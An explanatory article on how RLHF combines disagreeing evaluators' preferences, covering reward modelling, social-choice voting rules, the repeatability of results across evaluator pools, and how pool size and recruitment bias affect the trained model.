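# Combining evaluators' preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback: voting rules, small pools and repeatable results

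## How human judgements are turned into one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good output, such as a kind reply or a fair summary, but most people can pick the better of two. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT in 2022, and it has since become a standard stage in turning a raw language model into a usable assistant.

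The people who make these judgements are evaluators, whom much of the literature calls annotators, labellers or raters. Those who take part in one run of the process form its pool, which the developer normally wants to represent a much larger target population, such as everyone who will use the model. Evaluators disagree, especially on questions of taste, politics or morals, but training still has to produce one model, so some step has to combine their views. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, and in the last few years researchers have used its tools to ask which procedure should combine evaluators' views in RLHF. A related question is how far the outcome depends on the particular people in the pool. If a second pool, drawn in the same way, would have produced a different model, the first result was partly due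 to chance.

### One contested prompt, from start to finish

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, then trains the language model further using the reward model. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that established this recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

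Take the prompt "Is it wrong to eat meat?" The developer samples several responses from the instruction-following model. Suppose there are three:

- Response A argues that it is wrong.
- Response B sets out the main arguments on each side and gives no verdict.
- Response C argues that it is not wrong.

An evaluator sees the prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In some interfaces, evaluators also rate how strongly they prefer it, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred before training. In others, evaluators rank several responses. InstructGPT's evaluators ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. A chosen response may still be poor, because it only has to be better than the one it was compared with.

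The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a response. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

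When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the choices in the data come out as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a logistic loss:

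loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset, usually in a single pass because further passes tend to overfit.

In the last step the language model generates fresh responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

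average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and if the optimisation runs hard enough it turns up responses that score well and read badly. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

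### Where the disagreement goes

Suppose ten evaluators compare A with B, and seven prefer B. The total loss on this pair is smallest when the predicted chance of preferring B is 0.7, which puts B's score ahead by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Now suppose ten other evaluators all think B is better, but they are tired and each picks A three times in ten. On average they produce the same data, so the fitted gap is also about 0.85. The gap is the same whether three evaluators disagree with the rest about how the model should behave or all ten agree but sometimes make mistakes.

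*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the standard method's assumption that evaluators are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy observations of one underlying truth. The assumption does little harm on tasks where people largely agree, and the method has worked well on those tasks. It matters on the meat prompt because fitting the score also determines how much each side's view counts.

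The last training step then magnifies whatever gap in reward the fit has left. If the optimisation reaches its ideal solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this constant.) If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, the trained model gives B 70% of the time with β at 1, which matches the share of evaluators who preferred B. With β at 0.5, that rises to 84%. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of B are about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never gives the response that three evaluators in ten preferred. So β, which is meant to limit drift from the starting model, also controls how much of a minority's preference survives.

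A developer can settle the disagreement between evaluators earlier. Written instructions to favour balanced answers settle it before any judging begins, and the choice of whom to hire also settles it in part. Another option is to take a majority vote on each pair of responses and train only on the result, so that a seven-to-three split is treated as ten to nil. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this. A pipeline that relies on a single score per response has to resolve the disagreement at some stage, because one number cannot record that some people think a response is good and others think it is bad.

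### Voters, alternatives and cycles

In social choice theory, voters have preferences over alternatives, and an aggregation rule turns those preferences into one ranking, one choice or one probability distribution. For a single prompt, the evaluators are the voters and the responses are the alternatives. Fitting a reward model is therefore an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it as one. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

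Three evaluators are enough to show the main difficulty. Suppose they rank the responses to the meat prompt like this:

| Evaluator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | B | A |

Ben and Chloe prefer response B to A, while Ana and Ben prefer it to C. B therefore beats each of the others in a one-to-one majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

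Chloe then changes her ranking to C, A, B. She still likes C best, but she decides that an answer that takes a side, even the wrong one, is better than one that doesn't. Now Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle. Every response loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each evaluator's ranking is consistent. Such cycles underlie the best-known result in the field, Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of ranking three or more alternatives can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

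A reward model gives each response a single score, and scores can't form a cycle, so no reward model can reproduce this one. If all three evaluators judge all three pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A, B and C have the same score. The model then predicts a 50% preference for each response in a pair, although two of the three evaluators agree on which is better. Equal scores also provide no signal for shifting probability among the three responses in the last training step, so which one users see depends on how likely each was under the starting model.

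Even with Chloe's first ranking, which produces no cycle, the scores cannot fit the evaluators' preferences exactly. The best-fitting scores are about 0.47 for B, 0 for C and −0.47 for A. Under these scores, people would prefer B to A 72% of the time and B to C 61% of the time, but the evaluators split 67% to 33% on both. The fit is inexact because three scores have only two independent gaps between them, and these have to match three percentages.

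### How RLHF differs from an election

The three-person example is closer to an election than to real training data. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the theory often assumes that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the alternatives are unlimited, because any text could be a response. The reward model must also be able to score any response to any prompt, so Dai and Fleisig count each pairing of a prompt with a response as a separate alternative. Each evaluator sees a different, tiny sample of these pairings, with no guarantee about who judges what.

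A preference dataset can hide disagreement, because an entry typically records one evaluator's preference between two responses. If Ana is the only person who compares responses A and B to a prompt about eating meat, the data hold one vote for A, and the question looks unanimous. Ben's opposite view may enter only through another prompt, or not at all. He might judge a similar pair of responses about hunting. Since the same parameters produce the scores for both prompts, his choice and Ana's affect the fit in opposite directions, and how strongly they do so depends on how similar the two prompts are in the reward model's internal representation. Nobody can later count the votes on eating meat, and a majority cycle could exist in the population without leaving any trace in the data.

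An election also only has to pick one or more winners, while RLHF has to produce a reward model that can rate responses the evaluators never saw. Halpern and colleagues list three ways the result must generalise: from the responses people judged to new responses, from the developer's prompts to the prompts users write, and from the sampled evaluators to a broader population. The third has no counterpart in an ordinary election, where the voters are the people whose preferences count. An RLHF pool is at best a sample of those people, and a different sample would have supplied different comparisons and so produced a different reward model.

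Dai and Fleisig argue that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on generalising from a given set of preferences to new outputs, and has neglected how to combine those preferences. That focus is reasonable only if evaluators do not meaningfully disagree.

Some requirements from voting theory, such as that a response ranked first by a majority should win or that a rule should never produce a tie, have no clear meaning when the aim is to score every response. Other conditions have to be restated, which can change what they require. Dai and Fleisig treat evaluators as draws from a population, each with numerical preferences, and restate the Condorcet condition so that one response must outscore another whenever the population's average margin favours it. They intend this to capture majority preference, but an average, unlike a majority vote, depends on how strongly people feel. If two people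 prefer B by one point each and a third prefers A by five, the average favours A and the majority favours B. The two versions of the condition may well favour different answers on a moral question, and pairwise choices do not record how strongly anyone feels.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of training data. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a judgement from an AI model, and developers have shifted much of the comparing to models. In constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, a language model picks whichever response better fits a principle from a written document. Anthropic still uses human judgements too. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", while post-training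 as a whole aims at the values in Claude's constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's (2026) summary of Gemini's training content for the European Union both list human-preference data among the post-training material. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how customers can tune Gemini on their own preferred and dispreferred responses. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and data from vendors and professionals, but does not mention preference comparisons. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public. Using a written constitution does not remove the problem of combining views, since, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the document is itself the product of aggregating preferences about principles.

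## Setting the standard: would a second run give the same answer?

A developer who trains a reward model on one pool's judgements can't tell from the model which parts would have differed with other people in the pool. The direct way to find out is to repeat the process with a second pool. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran this kind of test on its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021, when two panels judged the same papers. As Berker, Armstrong and colleagues recount in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers, and observers took that as a sign that acceptance was arbitrary.

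### The argument for repeatability

Berker and colleagues carry the idea over to RLHF in a short passage. RLHF has to rely on a limited set of evaluators although it aims at broad societal alignment, they write, so aggregation rules whose results hold up under repetition can make the final model less arbitrary. They leave some of the steps unstated. A fuller reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

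1. A few people's judgements shape the behaviour of a model that affects many others.
2. Another pool, equally well chosen, might have produced different behaviour.
3. A difference in behaviour that rests only on who happened to be in the pool has no justification.
4. So, other things being equal, a process whose result survives a fresh draw of evaluators is less arbitrary than one whose result does not.

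Few people would dispute premise 1. Dai and Fleisig similarly describe RLHF as a setting in which some people's preferences determine a model's behaviour for everyone. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare evaluators with judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration, and evaluators prefer different replies depending on whether they put accuracy, referral to a doctor or calming the user first. A court's rulings turn into precedent slowly, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas an evaluator's choices can spread across millions of conversations as soon as the developer releases the model.

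Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it holds for some prompts and fails for others. If nearly everyone prefers a polite reply to a rude one, any pool will say so. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, show how uneven the picture can be within a single task. They trained 100 simple models on different subsamples of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. For one person all 100 models made the same prediction. For another they split, so that picking one model to deploy amounted to tossing a coin. Cooper and colleagues measure this with what they call self-consistency, the chance that two models trained on different samples agree about a given case. If B₀ of the B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, the estimate is

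self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

A 90–10 split among 100 models gives 0.82, and an even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value. With a more flexible type of model, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5. These models learned from criminal records, so we can't infer much from them about how often RLHF results would flip. But RLHF may well have the same mixture of cases where the result is stable and cases where it is close to chance, and an average over all prompts would hide this.

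Premise 3 is a moral claim. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish two kinds of arbitrary decision. The first is inconsistent, so similar people get different treatment because they came at a different time or met a different official. The second lacks a good reason, however consistently it is applied, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The repeatability argument is about the first kind. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, summarises a growing literature on the same worry, that an institution will struggle to justify an outcome on its merits if it depends on which of several equally defensible models the institution happens to use. The paper adds that there is little evidence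 on whether differences between models change final decisions. The same gap exists in RLHF. Two pools could produce different scores but assistants that behave alike, so a second run that compares only the scores may overstate the problem.

One can also doubt that arbitrariness alone wrongs anybody. A newspaper columnist who decides by coin toss which side to take on eating meat does no obvious harm, since readers can find other columnists. The complaint depends mostly on scale. When one assistant gives the same verdict to millions of people, an accident in recruiting evaluators has more influence than any single columnist, so premise 3 depends heavily on premise 1.

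### Five things called consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for at least five properties, and an argument for one of them is easily mistaken for an argument for another. Using the three responses to the meat prompt, they are:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | A fresh pool, drawn in the same way, gives the same result. |
| Reinforcement | If two separate groups each choose B, the two groups combined choose B. |
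| One person's stability over time | Ana makes the same choice when she sees the same pair again next month. |
| Stability when the list changes | Adding a reworded copy of A does not turn a win for B into a win for C. |
| Freedom from majority cycles | Majorities do not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. |

Berker and colleagues use "consistency" to mean repeatability, or how often two groups of voters get the same result. Voting theorists usually use it to mean reinforcement, which requires that if two groups get the same result separately, they also get it when combined. These two properties can conflict. Berker and colleagues propose a method that selects whichever voting rule gives the most repeatable result on a given set of rankings. Their method meets two conditions that, they prove, no method of selecting rules that treats all voters alike can satisfy together with a version of reinforcement.

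Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) use "consistent" differently in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They mean that a collective choice is coherent, and they worry that combining diverse feedback could produce cyclical preferences or logically contradictory conclusions. Berker and colleagues cite this paper in support of repeatable rules, but coherence and repeatability are independent. In a population made up in equal parts of people who think like Ana, Ben and the later Chloe, every large pool will produce the same majority cycle, which is incoherent but highly repeatable. A rule could also produce a coherent ranking from every pool, but a different one each time.

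A large pool's result may repeat even if its members would not repeat their own answers, because random errors tend to cancel. But evaluators' inconsistency can also push ratings in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that it shifted average harm ratings instead of cancelling out. A new pool with the same habits would reproduce the shift, so the developer would see two results that agree.

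### Repeating the wrong answer

A rule can pass a repeatability test by ignoring the evaluators. For example, a rule that always ranks B first gives the same result with every pool. Berker and colleagues exclude it by considering only rules that treat all evaluators alike (anonymity) and all responses alike (neutrality). Under neutrality, if every evaluator swapped A and B in their ranking, the two would also swap places in the output, but this rule would keep B first. A rule that declares all responses tied meets both conditions and also gives the same result every time, so Berker and colleagues count each tied pair as half a disagreement when they compare two rankings. With three responses there are three pairs, so the all-tied rule scores 1.5, the same as the average for two random rankings.

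They liken this to a standard practice in statistics. Among estimators that are right on average, statisticians look for the one with the lowest variance. Variance is exactly half the expected squared difference between two independent results, so this estimator is also the most repeatable. An estimator that always gives "seven" has no variance, but statisticians would rule it out because it isn't right on average.

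A voting rule can be neutral and anonymous and still be absurd. For example, reversing the output of any sensible voting rule, so that the least popular response comes first, gives a rule that still treats all people and all responses alike. It is also exactly as repeatable as the original, since reversing two rankings does not change the number of pairs they disagree on. Excluding it requires a condition about direction, such as unanimity, under which a rule must rank A above B if every evaluator prefers A to B. Berker and colleagues allow for this by letting a developer restrict the candidates to rules that satisfy unanimity, so that the selected rule does too. Repeatability is therefore useful only for choosing among rules that are acceptable on other grounds.

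Pools raise a similar difficulty. Suppose 60% of the target population prefers A, but the developer recruits through a platform where 80% of workers prefer B. Almost every pool of reasonable size will produce a majority for B, and hiring more people from the platform makes the wrong answer more repeatable. Cooper and colleagues point out that a learning process can be perfectly self-consistent and inaccurate. The repeatability standard concerns only the luck of the draw, which is all that changes in a second draw from the same platform, so it needs a separate check that the pool resembles the target population. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats alignment as a problem of matching the target population. A developer, like a court with a randomly chosen jury, makes decisions from a finite sample of people and issues, and has to ask how closely those decisions match what the whole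 population would support. A close match also ensures repeatability, because if every run lands within a small distance of the population's answer, any two runs lie within twice that distance of each other. The reverse doesn't follow, because two runs can be close together and both far from the population's answer.

The question put to evaluators can introduce its own bias. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), participants could accept several responses instead of choosing one. One response looked marginal once the researchers kept only the most accepted answer, which discarded four-fifths of that response's acceptances. According to the paper, forced choices may partly create the agreement they seem to measure. On the meat prompt, many people might find both A and B acceptable but lean slightly towards B. If they have to choose, pool after pool will show a clear win for B, and another run with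 the same question won't reveal that they also accept A.

Then there is the choice of rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. These rankings also contain a majority cycle. A third rule, ranked pairs, removes the narrowest majority in the cycle, A over B, so B wins. If pools of 23,000 people were drawn at random from a population that splits in the same proportions, each rule would give the same ranking in practically every run, so all three rules are repeatable even though they produce different winners.

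Real elections show something similar. Berker and colleagues took ballots from 25 elections in US cities, randomly divided the voters into two halves ten times, and applied a range of rules to each half. In 21 of the elections, at least one rule ranked the candidates identically in both halves every time, but it was not always the same rule. They conclude that different settings call for different rules. Choosing a rule to suit the setting partly moves the arbitrariness from the choice of evaluators to the choice of rule. But whoever chooses the rule can give reasons and publish the choice before any judgements come in, whereas nobody can give a reason why one set of evaluators turned up instead of another. Berker and colleagues add that a formal method for selecting the rule makes it harder for a powerful party to switch to whichever rule suits its interests.

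### Near-ties and fair draws

If the population divides almost evenly between A and B, the majority in any pool is close to a coin toss, and two runs will agree only about half the time. This disagreement isn't obviously a fault. Either answer would disappoint about half the population, and people often settle such questions by lot to give both sides the same chance. Conitzer and colleagues go further and suggest that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question, since any single answer leaves out considerations on one side.

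Premise 3 is therefore too strong as it stands, because equal chances can be a reason for a difference between two pools. But that reason applies only if the draw is even, and a skewed recruitment channel does not provide an even draw. A single draw also fixes the model's answer for all users until the developer trains again, and the last training step can turn a bare majority in the pool into an answer the model gives almost every time. A model that gave each answer about half the time would treat the two sides more equally. Its results would also be more repeatable, if one compares percentages rather than individual replies, because every large pool would lead to roughly the same even split.

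Cooper and colleagues handle close cases differently, by combining many models and making no prediction where the models' predictions differ too much. In RLHF, a developer might leave close comparisons out of the training data, or give them to someone who will explain their decision. Either way, the developer has to know which comparisons are close, and a single run with a few evaluators doesn't show that reliably.

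### What the evaluators are there to do

How much a repeated result proves also depends on why the developer is consulting the evaluators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for them, which developers seldom state and often mix.

Under the extension model, evaluators stand in for designers who do not have time to judge every case themselves. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them. Coyne treats InstructGPT as an example of this model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when selecting evaluators. Disagreement between evaluators then counts as noise, and a result that changes from pool to pool points to unclear instructions or poor training. A result that repeats shows that both pools understood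 the instructions in the same way. They may both have misread them, so the designers still need to compare some of the judgements with their own. The result may also be arbitrary because another equally competent team of designers might have written different instructions, which a new pool of evaluators will not reveal.

Under the evidence model, evaluators tell the designers something new, which may be a fact, such as whether a medicine dosage is correct. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for asking many people about facts. If they judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. With 101 evaluators who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and two such pools agree about 96% of the time. If a common misconception makes each evaluator right only 40% of the time,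 the majority is right about 2% of the time, but two pools still agree about 96% of the time. Agreement between pools therefore adds confidence only if there is another reason to think the evaluators know the subject.

The evidence may instead concern what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it would find a joke offensive. Evaluators are then like poll respondents. Coyne argues that the usual measures of agreement between individual evaluators are inappropriate here, because a divided population ought to produce a divided pool. Repeatability avoids this problem because it compares whole pools. If 70% of people prefer B, two people drawn at random will agree only 58% of the time, but support for B will be near 70% in any two large representative pools. The comparison should use these percentages, because a verdict of "B" from both pools would look the same whether B had 55% support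 or 95%. For the same reason, Coyne recommends that developers give the reward model the percentage instead of a yes or no.

The third role is authority. Coyne describes the evaluators in this role as a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give developers a reason to act because of who made them, whether or not they are correct. No single evaluator has this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to accept its decisions. The repeatability argument is weakest here. A new parliament may vote differently from the last one without voiding earlier laws, and a fair draw can likewise be enough to justify letting this group decide. Repetition still has a limited use, as a test of the group's claim to represent everyone else, on which its authority rests. If two groups selected in the same way reach opposite conclusions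 by wide margins, at least one of them has a weak claim.

Problems arise when a developer repeats a process under one role and reports the result under another. Screening evaluators for agreement with the designers makes pools more alike and results more repeatable, which is an improvement under the extension model. But if the developer then presents the result as what the public wants, its repeatability doesn't support that claim, because the screening removed many of the people who would have disagreed. Coyne calls such a mismatch between a pipeline and its public description misattribution. Vague instructions cause a related problem. If evaluators are told only to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some will apply what they take to be company policy, some their own judgement and some the standards of their community. Two pools with the same mixture of readings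 could agree closely on a result that doesn't represent any one of these standards.

Coyne advises choosing the evaluators' role separately for each kind of judgement: extension for style, evidence for dosages and offensiveness, and authority for whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. "Is it wrong to eat meat?" is most like the political case. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, Coyne accepts either extension or authority but rules out evidence. If response B won again with a second pool, a developer using the extension model could conclude that the evaluators had understood its instruction to be balanced. A developer that had convened a representative panel could conclude that another panel would probably back B too. Neither developer could treat the repeated result as evidence about whether eating meat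 is wrong.

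## Choosing the evaluators and how many to ask

Before collecting judgements, a developer has to decide how many people to ask and where to find them. Coyne notes that RLHF developers have answered these questions very differently, often without explaining why.

### Who the evaluators have been

The best-documented pools of evaluators are the oldest, and they were small. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, includes a voluntary survey that 21 of its evaluators answered. The respondents tended to be White and American. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, and five of them supplied about half the data, according to *WebGPT* (2021).

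InstructGPT's evaluators were about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that a small team made close communication easier. Most comparisons went to only one contractor because further opinions cost money. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a demographic survey, 52.6% of respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian and 31.6% as White. Ouyang and colleagues write that the group clearly did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

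For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic first recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later added people from Upwork. The researchers reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied dialogues. They did not select workers for agreement with their own judgements, and that agreement was only about 63%.

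Later documents contain much less detail about evaluators. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies. From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI published nothing further about how it chose its evaluators, and Anthropic wrote only that it worked with several data platforms. Today's pools may be far larger than 40, but outsiders can't check.

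### Small pools and narrow majorities

Suppose 52% of the target population prefers response A to response B. A developer draws a pool at random, each person votes once, and the majority decides. The pool gets the population's preference wrong if fewer than half its members prefer A, and the probability of this, e, can be calculated from the binomial distribution. Two independent pools agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². The table gives results for this population and for one split 60–40.

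| Pool size | Wrong majority, 52–48 | Two pools agree, 52–48 | Wrong majority, 60–40 | Two pools agree, 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 51% | 15% | 74% |
| 41 | 40% | 52% | 10% | 83% |
| 101 | 34% | 55% | 2% | 96% |
| 1,001 | 10% | 82% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

On the closer question, a pool about the size of InstructGPT's is hardly better than a coin toss at identifying the majority view. To reduce the chance of getting the wrong majority to 5%, the developer needs about 65 people if the population splits 60–40, about 1,700 if it splits 52–48 and about 6,800 if it splits 51–49. Each time the lead halves, the number of people needed roughly quadruples. The right pool size therefore depends on how evenly the population is divided. Forty people are plenty for finding out that users prefer polite replies, but far too few for a moral question on which the public is almost evenly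 split.

### Why more labels do not replace more people

One possible objection is that a reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons rather than 40 votes, and that what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. Forty evaluators who judge 1,000 pairs each produce 40,000 labels, which seems like a large sample.

It would be one if every label came from a different person. Suppose the developer wants to know how often the population prefers the more cautious of two responses. With 40,000 independent labels, the estimate would typically be off by about a quarter of a percentage point. But if Ana is a cautious person, she will tend to choose caution on prompt after prompt, and her thousandth label adds little to what the first few hundred showed. Survey statisticians describe this with the within-person correlation ρ, the correlation between two labels from the same evaluator.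 If each evaluator gives n labels, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent labels. Even with ρ at only 0.05, the design effect for 1,000 labels per evaluator is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 40,000 labels are then equivalent to about 785 independent ones, and the typical error is about 1.8 points instead of a quarter of a point.

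| Evaluators | Labels each | Total labels | Design effect | Independent labels they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 5.95 | 672 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 50.95 | 785 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 5.95 | 6,723 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 1.45 | 27,586 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 40 people, for a total of 40,000, raises the value of the data from 672 labels to 785. More labels from these people can never raise it above 40/0.05, or 800. Spreading the 40,000 labels over 4,000 people makes them worth 35 times as much. The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With 40 people, the 40,000 labels would be worth about 3,640 at a correlation of 0.01 and about 199 at 0.2. All these figures concern a general tendency across many prompts, whereas on the meat prompt alone, 40 evaluators provide 40 votes.

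The formula also assumes that everyone does the same amount of work. Suppose WebGPT's top five contractors each gave 10% of the data and the other 51 shared the rest equally. In terms of differences between people, that pool would be equivalent to only about 18 equal contributors (one divided by the sum of the squared shares).

Repeated judgements from an AI model have the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

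In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring that the same people rate many items. They used real human ratings of social media comments to simulate tests that compare a model with a deliberately degraded copy. The same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation treated the ratings of different comments as unconnected, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but the test needed 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch's raters together. The study is about evaluating models, not training them, but both rely on the same kind of data.

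Some evidence suggests that a small pool did little harm in InstructGPT's case. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The drop is small, so the reward models had mostly learned tastes that the contractors shared. However, all five groups had passed the same screening. The accuracy figures are also averages over all kinds of prompts, most of them everyday writing tasks, and could hide large differences on the few that divide people.

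### Larger and more varied pools

Two public datasets show what changes when researchers recruit evaluators more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. The researchers encouraged them to bring up their own values and topics that divide their communities. Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to match each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that such matching was feasible only in those two countries. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

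Participants' preferences differed even within clusters of near-identical prompts, such as the one in which fourteen people, seven religious and seven not, asked the models some version of "Does God exist?" The ranking of the models also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants from Asia and another rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the regional samples are smaller. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, the top ten models were fairly evenly matched and had no stable order.

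They also ran a simulation close to the developer's own problem. Pools of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people each picked the model they rated highest, and the researchers checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller pools more often picked a model that the wider population rated lower. Even the best choice left many people unsatisfied. In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

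The second dataset is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 evaluators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. By the researchers' count, Anthropic's published 2022 data came from 115 people. The average evaluator in Community Alignment gave about 65 labels, so if the within-person correlation is again 0.05, the dataset carries as much information as about 56,000 independent labels. That is about 70 times as much as the 40-person example, from six times as many labels. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, which most preference datasets don't offer. Ten votes are enough to distinguish a question on which nearly everyone agrees from one that divides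 people, but not a 52–48 split from a 60–40 one.

For the same paper, the polling company YouGov surveyed a separate group of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose between four responses to each. Three were handpicked, for example one traditional, one secular and one in between, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. In every country the average person was near the middle, but many people were well to either side. A developer who recruits from many countries therefore still needs a varied group within each.

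### Errors that a bigger pool does not fix

The figures in the majority table all shrink as the pool grows, because they come from random sampling. Bias doesn't shrink with pool size, as the earlier example of a skewed recruitment platform showed, and even a small skew matters. If 52% of the population prefers A but only 47% of a platform's workers do, a pool of 25 from the platform gets the population's majority wrong about 62% of the time, and a pool of 1,001 about 97% of the time. Two pools of 1,001 from the platform agree with each other 94% of the time, compared with 82% for two random pools of that size from the population.

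The two kinds of error combine according to a simple formula:

typical error = √(bias² + random error²)

For a pool of 100 people, the random error in a percentage is about 5 points. If the pool also has a bias of 5 points, the typical total error is 7.1 points. With 10,000 people, the random error falls to half a point, but the typical total error is still about 5 points, the same as for 100 people drawn without bias. Once the random error is smaller than the bias, money spent on more people from the same source is mostly wasted.

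In the PRISM simulation, Kirk and colleagues drew some pools of 100 people only from men, only from White participants or only from people aged 45 and over. In the US sample, the models chosen by men-only pools suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed pools. The models chosen by White-only pools suited the population slightly better on average but suited participants who were not White less well, so checking only the average would have missed the harm. *Hidden Consensus* cites further evidence that a pool's demographic make-up changes how the trained model behaves.

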